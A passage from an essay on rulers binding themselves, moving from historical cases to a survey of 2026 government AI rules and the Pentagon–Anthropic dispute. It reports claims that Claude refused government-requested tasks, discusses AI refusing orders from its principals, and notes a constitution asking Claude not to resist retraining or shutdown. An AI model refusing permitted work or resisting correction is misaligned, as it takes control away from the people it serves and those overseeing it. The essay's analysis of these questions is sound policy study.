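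Cameron bound himself to make his commitment to his coalition partner credible. He gave up the chance of a snap election and in return got a partner willing to support him for a full term. He probably wasn't acting on a considered view about how often countries should vote. The Constitution Unit's *Fixed Term Parliaments* (2010) noted that the government introduced its bill two months after publishing the coalition programme, leaving almost no time for public consultation. Some of his own MPs resented the bargain. In Parallel Parliament's *Repeal of the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 Debate* (2014), the Conservative Sir William Cash complained about the Liberal Democrats' power over the Act and other matters.

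The Liberal Democrats lost that power in 2015, when they fell to eight seats and the Conservatives won a majority. The Act remained law, but it didn't stop Theresa May from calling an election almost three years early. In April 2017 she easily got the 434 votes she needed from MPs, because the Labour opposition could hardly vote to keep her in office, but she lost her majority in the election.

The Act constrained Boris Johnson in 2019, although Pattie, Johnston and Rossiter (2020) argue that it was in many respects a dead letter long before its repeal, which is a good description of 2017. By September 2019 Johnson had lost his majority in the Commons, and he wanted an election before Britain's planned departure from the European Union on 31 October. Opposition MPs feared that he would use the campaign to leave without a deal. Under the old arrangement he could have asked the Queen for an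 election. Under the Act he needed 434 votes in the Commons, and he fell short all three times he asked.

At the end of October, after the EU had agreed to postpone the departure, Johnson introduced a short bill that set an election for 12 December. The bill needed only a simple majority, and Labour now supported it. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 A deeper look* describes this as bypassing the Act with new legislation. The two-thirds rule had the same weakness as the Polish one that Elster describes, since a simple majority could legislate around it. But Johnson didn't have a simple majority of his own, so the Act delayed him for eight weeks, during which he missed his deadline for leaving the EU.

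Johnson won a large majority in December 2019 on a manifesto that promised to repeal the Fixed-term Parliaments Act. The repealing law received royal assent on 24 March 2022 and revived the monarch's power to dissolve Parliament, according to Wikipedia's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011*. The Act had therefore stayed in force for almost seven years after the Liberal Democrats lost their leverage. During that time it obstructed a prime minister only when opposition MPs had both the votes and the wish to use it against him.

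### Chile's junta and its constitution

Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* that Augusto Pinochet, who commanded Chile's army, shared power with the rest of the junta, although he is usually remembered as a dictator who ruled alone. The commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police took power together on 11 September 1973, and each wanted protection from the others. In 1974 and 1975 they agreed on rules that made Pinochet president but required the junta to pass laws unanimously, so any commander could veto a law that Pinochet wanted.

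Barros bases this on the junta's records, including verbatim transcripts of its meetings. A retired officer lent him the records.

Valenzuela's *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile* (1997) gives Pinochet's colleagues much less credit for constraining him. The commanders had originally planned to rotate the presidency of the junta each year, but Pinochet kept it and used Chile's tradition of strong presidents to place himself above them. In 1978 the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, opposed a plebiscite asking Chileans to express support for Pinochet, and Pinochet removed him from the junta. The members' veto was a much weaker check on Pinochet if they could lose their posts for using it.

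Both accounts agree that the constitution of 1980 was not meant to restrain Pinochet. Barros finds that its main text was designed to contain future civilian politicians. It bound them in familiar ways, with unelected senators, a National Security Council, and limits on a president's power to dismiss military commanders. Twenty-nine transitional articles suspended almost all of the main text for the military's remaining years in power, named Pinochet president for eight years from March 1981, and left the junta as the legislature.

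Valenzuela explains why this arrangement included a vote that Pinochet could lose. Pinochet seems to have wanted a sixteen-year term, but his advisers persuaded him that this would look bad at home and abroad. They split it into two eight-year terms, with a plebiscite in between on a single candidate whom the commanders would choose unanimously. As one of the commanders, Pinochet could veto anyone else. If voters rejected the candidate, the government would have to hold open elections within about a year. The plebiscite seemed to carry little risk in 1980, since the regime had "won" the 1978 plebiscite with no electoral register and no opposition access to television. It won the vote on the constitution in the same way.

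Two of the new rules applied to the junta from 1981. It could no longer amend the constitution without a plebiscite, and a constitutional tribunal had to review the laws that put the constitution into practice. The tribunal's most important ruling came in 1985. The government had argued that the new laws on electoral registers, parties and the supervision of elections should apply only after the second presidential term began. This delay would have exempted the plebiscite from those laws and let the government run it under the old conditions. The tribunal refused, and held that an independent electoral court must supervise the plebiscite. One of the judges, whom the National Security Council had appointed, later said that the plebiscite had to be transparent to be constitutional.

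As a result, the opposition got a new electoral register, fifteen free minutes of television a day and the right to have its own people at every polling table. The government could still have cheated, for instance by closing the register before its opponents had signed up. According to Valenzuela, it didn't because the opposition prepared its own count, the American ambassador and the Catholic bishops pressed for a fair vote, and Pinochet was too confident of winning. About 90% of adults had registered by the vote on 5 October 1988, which Pinochet lost by 54.7% to 43%.

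Pinochet did not accept the result willingly. He called the other commanders to the presidential palace after midnight. On his way in, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told a reporter that the opposition had won. The DIA, the American military's intelligence agency, reported that he did so to limit Pinochet's options. Pinochet angrily demanded extraordinary powers, produced a document for the commanders to sign and spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused, and so did the others, according to the BBC's *Chile's Gen Pinochet 'tried to cling to power' in 1988*. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990.

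Matthei's behaviour supports parts of both accounts. He later said he would have preferred a different candidate in 1988 but had backed Pinochet to keep the armed forces united, which suggests Valenzuela is right that Pinochet usually got his way. But Barros seems right about why the rules held on the night. Pinochet needed the other commanders' signatures, they had their own forces, and he could not remove them all at once. The constitution also made it easier for them to refuse, because they could say they were following the rules rather than siding with the opposition.

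These rules protected the commanders far more than anyone else. Barros shows that before the constitution took effect, no institution could restrain the junta when its members agreed, and that the courts failed to protect people from the massive repression after the coup. *Dictatorship and the Rule of Law (2003)* argues that a form of the rule of law operated within the regime, particularly in its last nine years. Like the captains in Myerson's model, the commanders were protected because their leader needed them.

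The military government's supporters had strengthened the presidency and given it an eight-year term when they expected Pinochet to hold it. After the defeat, they expected one of his opponents to hold it instead, and they wanted to halve the term. But the junta could no longer amend the constitution without a plebiscite, which it would probably lose without the opposition's support, so they had to negotiate. Pinochet benefited more from the limits on dismissing commanders, which helped him remain head of the army until 1998.

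### The English Crown and its creditors

Pinochet tried to escape a rule he had made after one defeat, but an English king who borrowed money had a reason to break his word every time a payment fell due. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for a year at 10% interest. At the end of the year he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. He then stopped paying interest, and the lenders didn't get their money back until 1628, after his death.

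North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain why a king's concern for his reputation isn't enough to make him repay his debts. Suppose he owes 100 and can expect to gain 15 a year from future loans if he repays. (These numbers are invented.) If he values each year 90% as much as the one before, those future gains are worth 135 to him today, and he repays. If a war threatens his throne and that figure falls to 80%, the gains are worth only 60, and he keeps the money. Lenders who understand this will charge him higher interest even in peacetime, or refuse to lend.

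After Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could not raise new taxes or change the terms of its loans without Parliament's consent, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new loans. The Bank of England, which lenders founded in 1694, could not lend to the Crown unless Parliament agreed. Many wealthy lenders had representatives in Parliament, so the Crown now needed its creditors' consent to break the terms of their loans.

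North and Weingast's main evidence is how much people were then willing to lend. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which was a rise from under 3% of national income to about 40%. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. If lenders had thought the government was becoming less reliable, it would have had to pay higher interest rates as it borrowed more.

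Parliament imposed the limits of the Glorious Revolution on the Crown, though scholars often cite them as a case of a ruler tying his own hands. North and Weingast write that the changes were "forced, often violently, upon the Crown." Parliament's side had executed one king and driven out another, James II, who had governed without most of these limits and didn't choose them. William accepted the limits together with the throne, somewhat as Myerson's leader accepts a strong court before he has won anything. He then had good reason not to resist them, because the arrangement paid for his war against France. Annual government spending rose from £1.8 million to £7.9 million in nine years. Holmes's point that elites bind themselves when they gain by it explains William's cooperation better than it explains where the limits came from.

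North and Weingast think that several things kept Parliament from cheating lenders itself, including independent courts and a rule that only the Crown could propose spending. They concede that the designers worried much more about restraining the Crown than about restraining Parliament, and that the checks on Parliament weakened as the Crown declined later in the eighteenth century. Parliament kept paying mainly because the people it represented wanted to be repaid, so giving up the power to default was little sacrifice.

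Later economic historians have questioned how much the settlement achieved. Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), found no sign in the returns on land and other private assets that property became more secure after 1688. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), found that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades, and that wars strongly affected them. North and Weingast's own figures are compatible with this criticism. England was still paying 14% interest five years after the revolution, while Holland had been borrowing at 4% before it. The later Stuart kings had also borrowed more than £1 million before Charles II stopped payments in 1672.

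David Stasavage's objection matters more for the study of self-binding. In *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007), he argues that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, the party closer to the creditors, were in control than when the Tories were. The formal rules were the same under both parties. If he is right, Parliament's veto reassured lenders only when people who shared their interests could use it.

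### Whether the limits outlasted the veto

Cameron couldn't govern without the Liberal Democrats' votes, Pinochet couldn't overturn the plebiscite without the navy and air force, and William couldn't fight France without Parliament's money. None of them could easily get what he needed elsewhere. All three cases support the classical liberal view, recalled in the foreword to Barros's book, that only a divided government can be a limited one.

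These cases provide less evidence about whether a limit can survive once the ruler no longer needs the people who insisted on it. In England the question never arose, because Parliament's hold over the Crown grew stronger. In Chile the other commanders still had their forces on the night of the plebiscite, so nobody can tell whether the tribunal and the constitution would have stopped Pinochet without the commanders. Leigh's removal ten years earlier suggests that they might not have. Only the British case tests this. The limit survived the original partner's departure from government, but the next government that had a secure majority and wanted its freedom back repealed it. A majority government had left the Act alone for two years after 2015, which shows that a limit can also last for a while because nobody has a pressing reason to repeal it.

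Loyal AI could make a ruler less dependent on the people who insist on limits. If Pinochet had commanded machines that could seize Santiago and hold off the other armed services, he would have needed Matthei's signature less.

### George Washington's departure

George Washington decided not to seek a third term in 1796, though he would very probably have won and had no coalition partner or junta to satisfy. He had wanted to leave after his first term, but his friend Elizabeth Willing Powel helped persuade him to stay, according to Mount Vernon's *Saying Goodbye*. By the end of his second term, he was tired of personal attacks. He also feared that if he died in office, Americans would come to see the presidency as a post for life, as Mount Vernon's *George Washington's Farewell Address* explains.

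Washington's retirement after two terms was admirable restraint rather than self-binding, because he declined a third term without ruling out a later one or making it harder to seek. He could have stood again in 1800 if he had lived. He also didn't think that presidents should have to leave after two terms. In 1788 he had written to the Marquis de Lafayette that he saw no reason to deprive the country of a man it needed in an emergency. *George Washington, Presidential Term Limits, and the Problem of Reluctant Political Leadership* (Peabody, 2001) calls the common view of his part in the two-term tradition "misconceived". Thomas Jefferson was the first to turn down a third term on principle.

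Washington's example bound his successors, if anyone, because a president who wanted a third term now had to explain why he deserved more than Washington had taken. This gave rivals and voters a clear point at which to object. But it worked only if they did object, and it did not reduce the powers of the office. A president who never gives his leader-loyal AI system an unlawful order would be restraining himself in the same way, and the next president would inherit the system.

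Scheinman observes in *The First President Gives Notice* that Washington's two-term precedent largely held until the Twenty-second Amendment. Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880, but his party chose someone else. Theodore Roosevelt tried in 1912 and lost the election. Franklin Roosevelt ran in 1940, with much of Europe at war, and voters gave him a third term despite the tradition.

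## Existing rules on state use of AI and whom they bind

As of late November 2026, most rules on government AI restrict agencies, soldiers or suppliers rather than the leaders who make the rules. The governments of the European Union have gone further than most towards restricting themselves, but they exempted military and national security uses, where a leader could do the most harm. An official can often set aside a written rule on government AI with a memo that few people outside his department will read, whereas later presidents could break George Washington's unwritten two-term custom only in full view of the voters.

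### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and penalising them for it in unrelated matters. The ban covers public authorities as well as companies. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a short list of purposes, and only if a court or an independent authority approves. In an emergency they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours.

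The EU AI Act restricts the police forces and ministries of the national governments whose ministers voted for it, and none of those governments can repeal it alone. The EU is one of the few outside enforcers that Elster thought could bind a society.

But under Article 2(3), the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence service or a private contractor. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. The Council, where national ministers vote, added defence and national security in its December 2022 negotiating position. So the governments themselves widened the exclusion to cover the agencies that usually answer most directly to a country's leader.

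The legal argument for excluding national security was that the EU's treaties leave it to each member state, so a law that reached into it might have been beyond the EU's powers. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in a case about phone and internet records, that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security. The word "exclusively" also limits the exclusion, so if an intelligence service lends its facial-recognition system to detectives investigating burglaries, the Act applies to that use. The harder case is a government that declares a protest movement a threat to national security and uses the system only against that movement. The AI Act would not apply, though the country's own constitution and human rights law still would.

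Governments kept a smaller advantage in the rules on penalties, since each member state decides how far fines can apply to its own public bodies. According to the National Law Review, amendments that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 at the earliest. High-risk systems include many used for policing and border control. The delay applies to companies too, so it isn't an exemption designed for ministers, but some ministers will have left office before the duties begin.

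### American agencies and their suppliers

In the United States, the president's budget office sets the general rules for agencies' use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, replaced one from the Biden administration. It requires agencies that rely on AI for decisions with serious effects on people, such as who receives a benefit, to test the system beforehand, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these precautions for a particular system after finding in writing that they would increase the overall risk or obstruct critical operations. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing.

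Neither memorandum covers national security systems, which include the computers agencies use for intelligence and for commanding troops, and neither memorandum gives the president any duties. M-25-21 uses a statutory definition of "agency" that mentions the Executive Office of the President, so it may cover some White House staff. But the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president himself isn't an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the budget office that wrote the memoranda reports to him.

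A department can set itself stricter rules and later loosen them. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised directive under which the chief AI officer of the Department of Homeland Security can waive any of its requirements, "including prohibited uses of AI". He has to consult other officials and document his reasons, and he can't waive a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. The department kept its ban on arresting or searching people solely because of an AI system's output, but he could apparently waive that ban too, unless a higher rule required it.

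President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, restricts suppliers by limiting what agencies may buy. Companies that sell language models to agencies have to make them truthful and politically neutral. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. The budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025.

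The neutrality rule lets developers build partisan judgments into a model's answers only if the user prompts them or can readily see them. A company therefore can't sell the government a model that secretly favours one party, but a White House aide can tell a neutral model to write for one party as often as they like. That is reasonable for office software, because speechwriters need to write partisan speeches. But it means the order does little to achieve Forethought's aim that government AI should not serve partisan interests. The president can also revoke the order at any time.

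### Weapons and the chain of command

The U.S. Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, three senior officials must approve development and three must approve use. Weapons that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision don't need this approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. Kathleen Hicks approved the directive as deputy secretary, so the office that made the rule can also grant exceptions to it.

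The directive applies to the whole department, including the secretary's own office, but not to the president, who can order the secretary to change it. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. *Law-Following AI* describes agents that kill a senator by hacking his campaign bus. Those agents would probably fall outside the directive, so no one would need to request a waiver.

Even where the directive applies, it doesn't require weapons to be able to refuse illegal orders. It requires a weapon to attack within the limits of time and place that its commander and operator intend, and it requires them to obey the law of war. If they intend a crime, they can use a well-designed weapon to commit it. Protection against illegal orders therefore depends on having operators who can refuse them.

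On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, as part of the White House's broader *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and the department doesn't seem to have published a new version since.

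NSPM-11 applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national-security role. It bars them from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. The president made commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, but not himself. A White House summary, *Fact Sheet* (2026), describes a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter".

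The memorandum's definition of the chain of command could matter more than its author intended. It defines the chain as the succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". On a strict reading, a president who orders a crime is no longer acting through it, and an AI system that refuses the order is respecting the chain of command. But nobody outside the executive can insist on this reading, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* finds that the text does not settle whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, and accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil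 liberties.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure that companies can't disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. This has a good military justification, since soldiers shouldn't have to worry that a supplier will switch off their equipment during a battle. But it also weakens the supplier, the one outsider that might have acted like Elster's bank.

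As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions lasting up to a year and must report them within 30 days to two of the president's assistants, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress.

Trump's memorandum replaced one that Joe Biden had issued in October 2024, three months after withdrawing from that year's election. Biden's version barred national-security agencies from some uses of AI. It applied for only about three months of his own term and stayed formally in force for more than sixteen months under Trump, so it mostly bound his successor's officials. As with the ethics pledges, a later president could revoke it with just a signature.

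### What Congress has added

Congress has begun to attach conditions that the Pentagon can't remove on its own. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver of Directive 3000.09, or of any directive that replaces it, and to give the reasons and expected duration. This makes waivers riskier without forbidding them. Norway did the same with instructions to its central bank by requiring the government to report them to parliament. But under the U.S. rule, a weapon may be used before Congress learns of the waiver, and the secretary can put details in a classified annex.

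In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* explains that the draft would write the requirement of appropriate human judgment into law. The department already follows that standard under its own directive, so a commander's formal duties would change little. The main difference is that a secretary could no longer drop the standard by reissuing the directive.

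Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control the committees from 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). By 12 November they had at least 255 seats in the House and, with allied independents, 55 in the Senate. That is enough to pass limits in the House and hold hearings in both chambers, but well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Their position is roughly that of Wisconsin's legislators in 2018, who could restrict a rival's office, except that the president can veto the restrictions.

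Rules for subordinates also need people to apply them. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six principles for responsible AI, including monitoring systems after deployment. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements didn't match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

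Some of these projects were at an early stage, and ten answers are too few to describe 300 projects. Still, the survey suggests that an administration can weaken a limit on its subordinates without repealing it. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A sharp conflict over who may limit state AI arose from a $200 million agreement that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

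In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which let it bar military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon also bought from other suppliers, as any customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can do. The designation was a much heavier penalty because it also affected Anthropic's business with other companies.

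The Pentagon's case rests on who should decide. It argues that voters choose a president and Congress makes laws about surveillance and war, and that neither has asked a private company to add its own restrictions. It also argues that a commander needs to know the software will work when he gives a lawful order. Anthropic argues that it may decline to sell its product for particular uses, that it was open about its limits, and that the government punished it for criticising official policy.

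Anthropic and the government each won in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found unlawful retaliation. Lin wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

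On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

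Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) shows that the majority did not require Anthropic to have much control over the software. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions on which Claude had supposedly refused tasks the government requested, though Anthropic had later resolved the problem.

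This reasoning could affect any supplier of law-following AI. The supplier has to train the AI to refuse unlawful orders, and under the majority's test a department that disagreed about what was lawful could treat the refusals as evidence against the supplier. The supplier could argue that no contract authorises crimes, and might well win, but it would have to risk its other military business to find out. Suppliers would be safer if Congress required the refusals, since the department could hardly penalise a company for obeying a statute.

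Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it.

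Anthropic tried to bind its customer with its two conditions, and the department tried to bind its supplier with its demand. The Pentagon is right that a company's directors, who are unelected and have their own interests, make poor guardians of the constitution. But "all lawful purposes" leaves the executive to interpret the law for itself initially, often in secret. Anthropic's conditions were also narrow, and neither would have stopped a president from using AI to purge the electoral roll, as in the four-draft example.

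### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, as did Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Trump said he would choose the person who oversees it.

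The companies have made promises about their own conduct, and outside auditors could make those promises more credible. The president promised much less. Two weeks earlier, Axios had reported his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Taken literally, this would mean that everyone except the president has a supervisor. His successor would have the same freedom, even if he considered that person neither strong nor smart.

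### China's rules and a system that officials switched off

China's national internet regulator and six other central bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their systems from producing content that incites people to overthrow the state. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a ministry can use a system internally without following them. Later rules, such as those on human-like chat services that took effect in July 2026, also mainly cover what companies offer to users.

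China has also used AI to watch its own officials. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* in February 2019 that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies had built a system called "Zero Trust". It could search more than 150 protected government databases for warning signs such as an unusual property transfer or a contract awarded to an official's relative. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had built the road it had claimed money for.

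According to Chen, the system had identified 8,721 officials since 2012. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The system ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's total, and several of them had switched it off. One researcher on the project said officials there might be uncomfortable with the new technology. They may also have had better reasons to switch it off, since it could flag someone as corrupt without showing how it reached that result, and an inspector still had to find the evidence.

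Zero Trust was a limit on subordinate officials, and it failed because they could turn it off. China's central leadership had the power to keep it running but seems not to have thought it worth a conflict with local governments. Chen's report is more than seven years old and relies largely on accounts from people involved in the project, so it can't show what such systems do today. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone proposed applying the system to the national leadership.

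### What the developers tell their models

A government that buys an AI system also gets some of the rules that the developer trained into it. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, describing the character and priorities it wants the model to have. One of its absolute prohibitions is on helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

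To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process such as an election or through fraud and coercion, whether courts and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic adds that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power. The constitution therefore covers some of the lawful orders that Davidson calls a hard case. The drawback is that Claude has to make political judgments that reasonable people will dispute, and the Pentagon objects to something close to this.

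The sentence about Anthropic binds the company itself on paper, and it would matter if a future executive asked Claude for help with a coup. But Anthropic wrote the constitution and can rewrite it. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown by the company, even when Claude disagrees. It has a good reason for this, since training may go wrong in ways the model can't detect, and people must be able to correct it. So Claude can refuse an illegitimate order from the company but shouldn't fight the retraining that would make it obey. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to keep its own official channels from training Claude harmfully, but outsiders have to take much of that on trust.

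OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then those from users. In its general principles, OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes. The models also shouldn't adopt OpenAI's revenue as a goal. These rules restrict what OpenAI's products do for customers and, to a degree, for OpenAI, but OpenAI can change the top-level rules.

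The AI models that governments use can differ from the public versions. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. In 2024 it announced exceptions to its usage policy letting selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship and malicious hacking. In 2025 it introduced models for national-security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. Intelligence analysts need a model that will discuss intelligence, but citizens can't assume that their government's model will refuse the same requests as the public version.

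Published tests of refusal mostly concern users who are not officials. AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko and colleagues released in 2024, contains 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud and cybercrime, and several leading models carried out many of them without being jailbroken. Those models are now old and, more importantly, a request from an anonymous fraudster differs from an order that reaches a model through official channels, with a minister's name on it and a legal memo attached. A useful test would take the version of a model that the government has actually deployed, give it the same unlawful order in the names of a clerk, a minister and a president, with and without the memo, and compare the refusals.

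A developer can quickly drop a limit it has placed on itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. That may well be right, but it was also true in 2023, and the pledge was most likely to matter when competition made it hard to keep. Hobbes's remark about the man who is bound only to himself applies here, because no outsider could enforce the promise.

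Anthropic dropped this limit on itself in the same month that it refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon. A critic could call that an example of preferring to bind others, though the company lost an important customer by refusing.

### The rules side by side

The table sorts these rules by who made them and who can escape them.

| Rule | Author | Who is bound | Exemptions | Who can waive or repeal it |
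|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU Parliament and Council | Companies and public authorities | Military, defence and national security | EU legislature repeals; courts or independent bodies approve some police uses |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | President's budget office | Federal agencies | National security systems; the president by omission | Agency AI chiefs waive precautions; the budget office repeals |
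| Homeland Security AI directive | The department | Its staff | The department's inspector general | Its AI chief waives; the department repeals |
| "Woke AI" order | President | Suppliers, through contracts | Partisan output that users ask for; possible national-security exceptions | President |
| Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department | The department | Cyber capabilities and some defensive weapons; the president by omission | Deputy secretary waives approvals, with notice to Congress; the department repeals |
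| NSPM-11 | President | National-security agencies and suppliers | The president by omission | Agency heads grant contract exceptions; the president repeals |
| White House accord | President and six companies | The companies | The government's own use of AI | The companies can abandon it |
| China's generative-AI measures | Seven central bodies | Providers of public services | Use that isn't offered to the public | The same bodies |
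| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | Anthropic | The military customer | None for the two uses in dispute | Anthropic, though the customer can leave |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic | Claude and, in part, Anthropic | Some specialised models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI | Its models and their users | OpenAI's own rules rank highest | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Anthropic | Anthropic | None that mattered | Anthropic, which dropped it |

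In most rows, the author of the limit, or someone who answers to the author, can also lift it. The Act is the main exception, because a European prime minister who wanted to use banned social scoring would need other governments and the European Parliament to agree to change the law.

### Rules that reach the head of government

American presidents have signed several of the documents in the table, but none of the American ones requires a government AI system to refuse a president. The nearest rule on a leader's own use of AI came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This restrains each leader only slightly, since a president who makes the decision himself satisfies it.

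The framework accompanying Biden's memorandum on national-security AI went a little further by requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The people who carry out a launch order can refuse an illegal one, and because the rule covered "executing" the decision, a president couldn't replace them all with software. When Trump replaced the memorandum in 2026, he also rescinded its associated guidance.

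Congress had by then put a similar idea into law. The defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed four weeks before he left office, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute a president's nuclear decisions. A later president can't revoke that policy by executive order, but the act sets no penalty for ignoring it.
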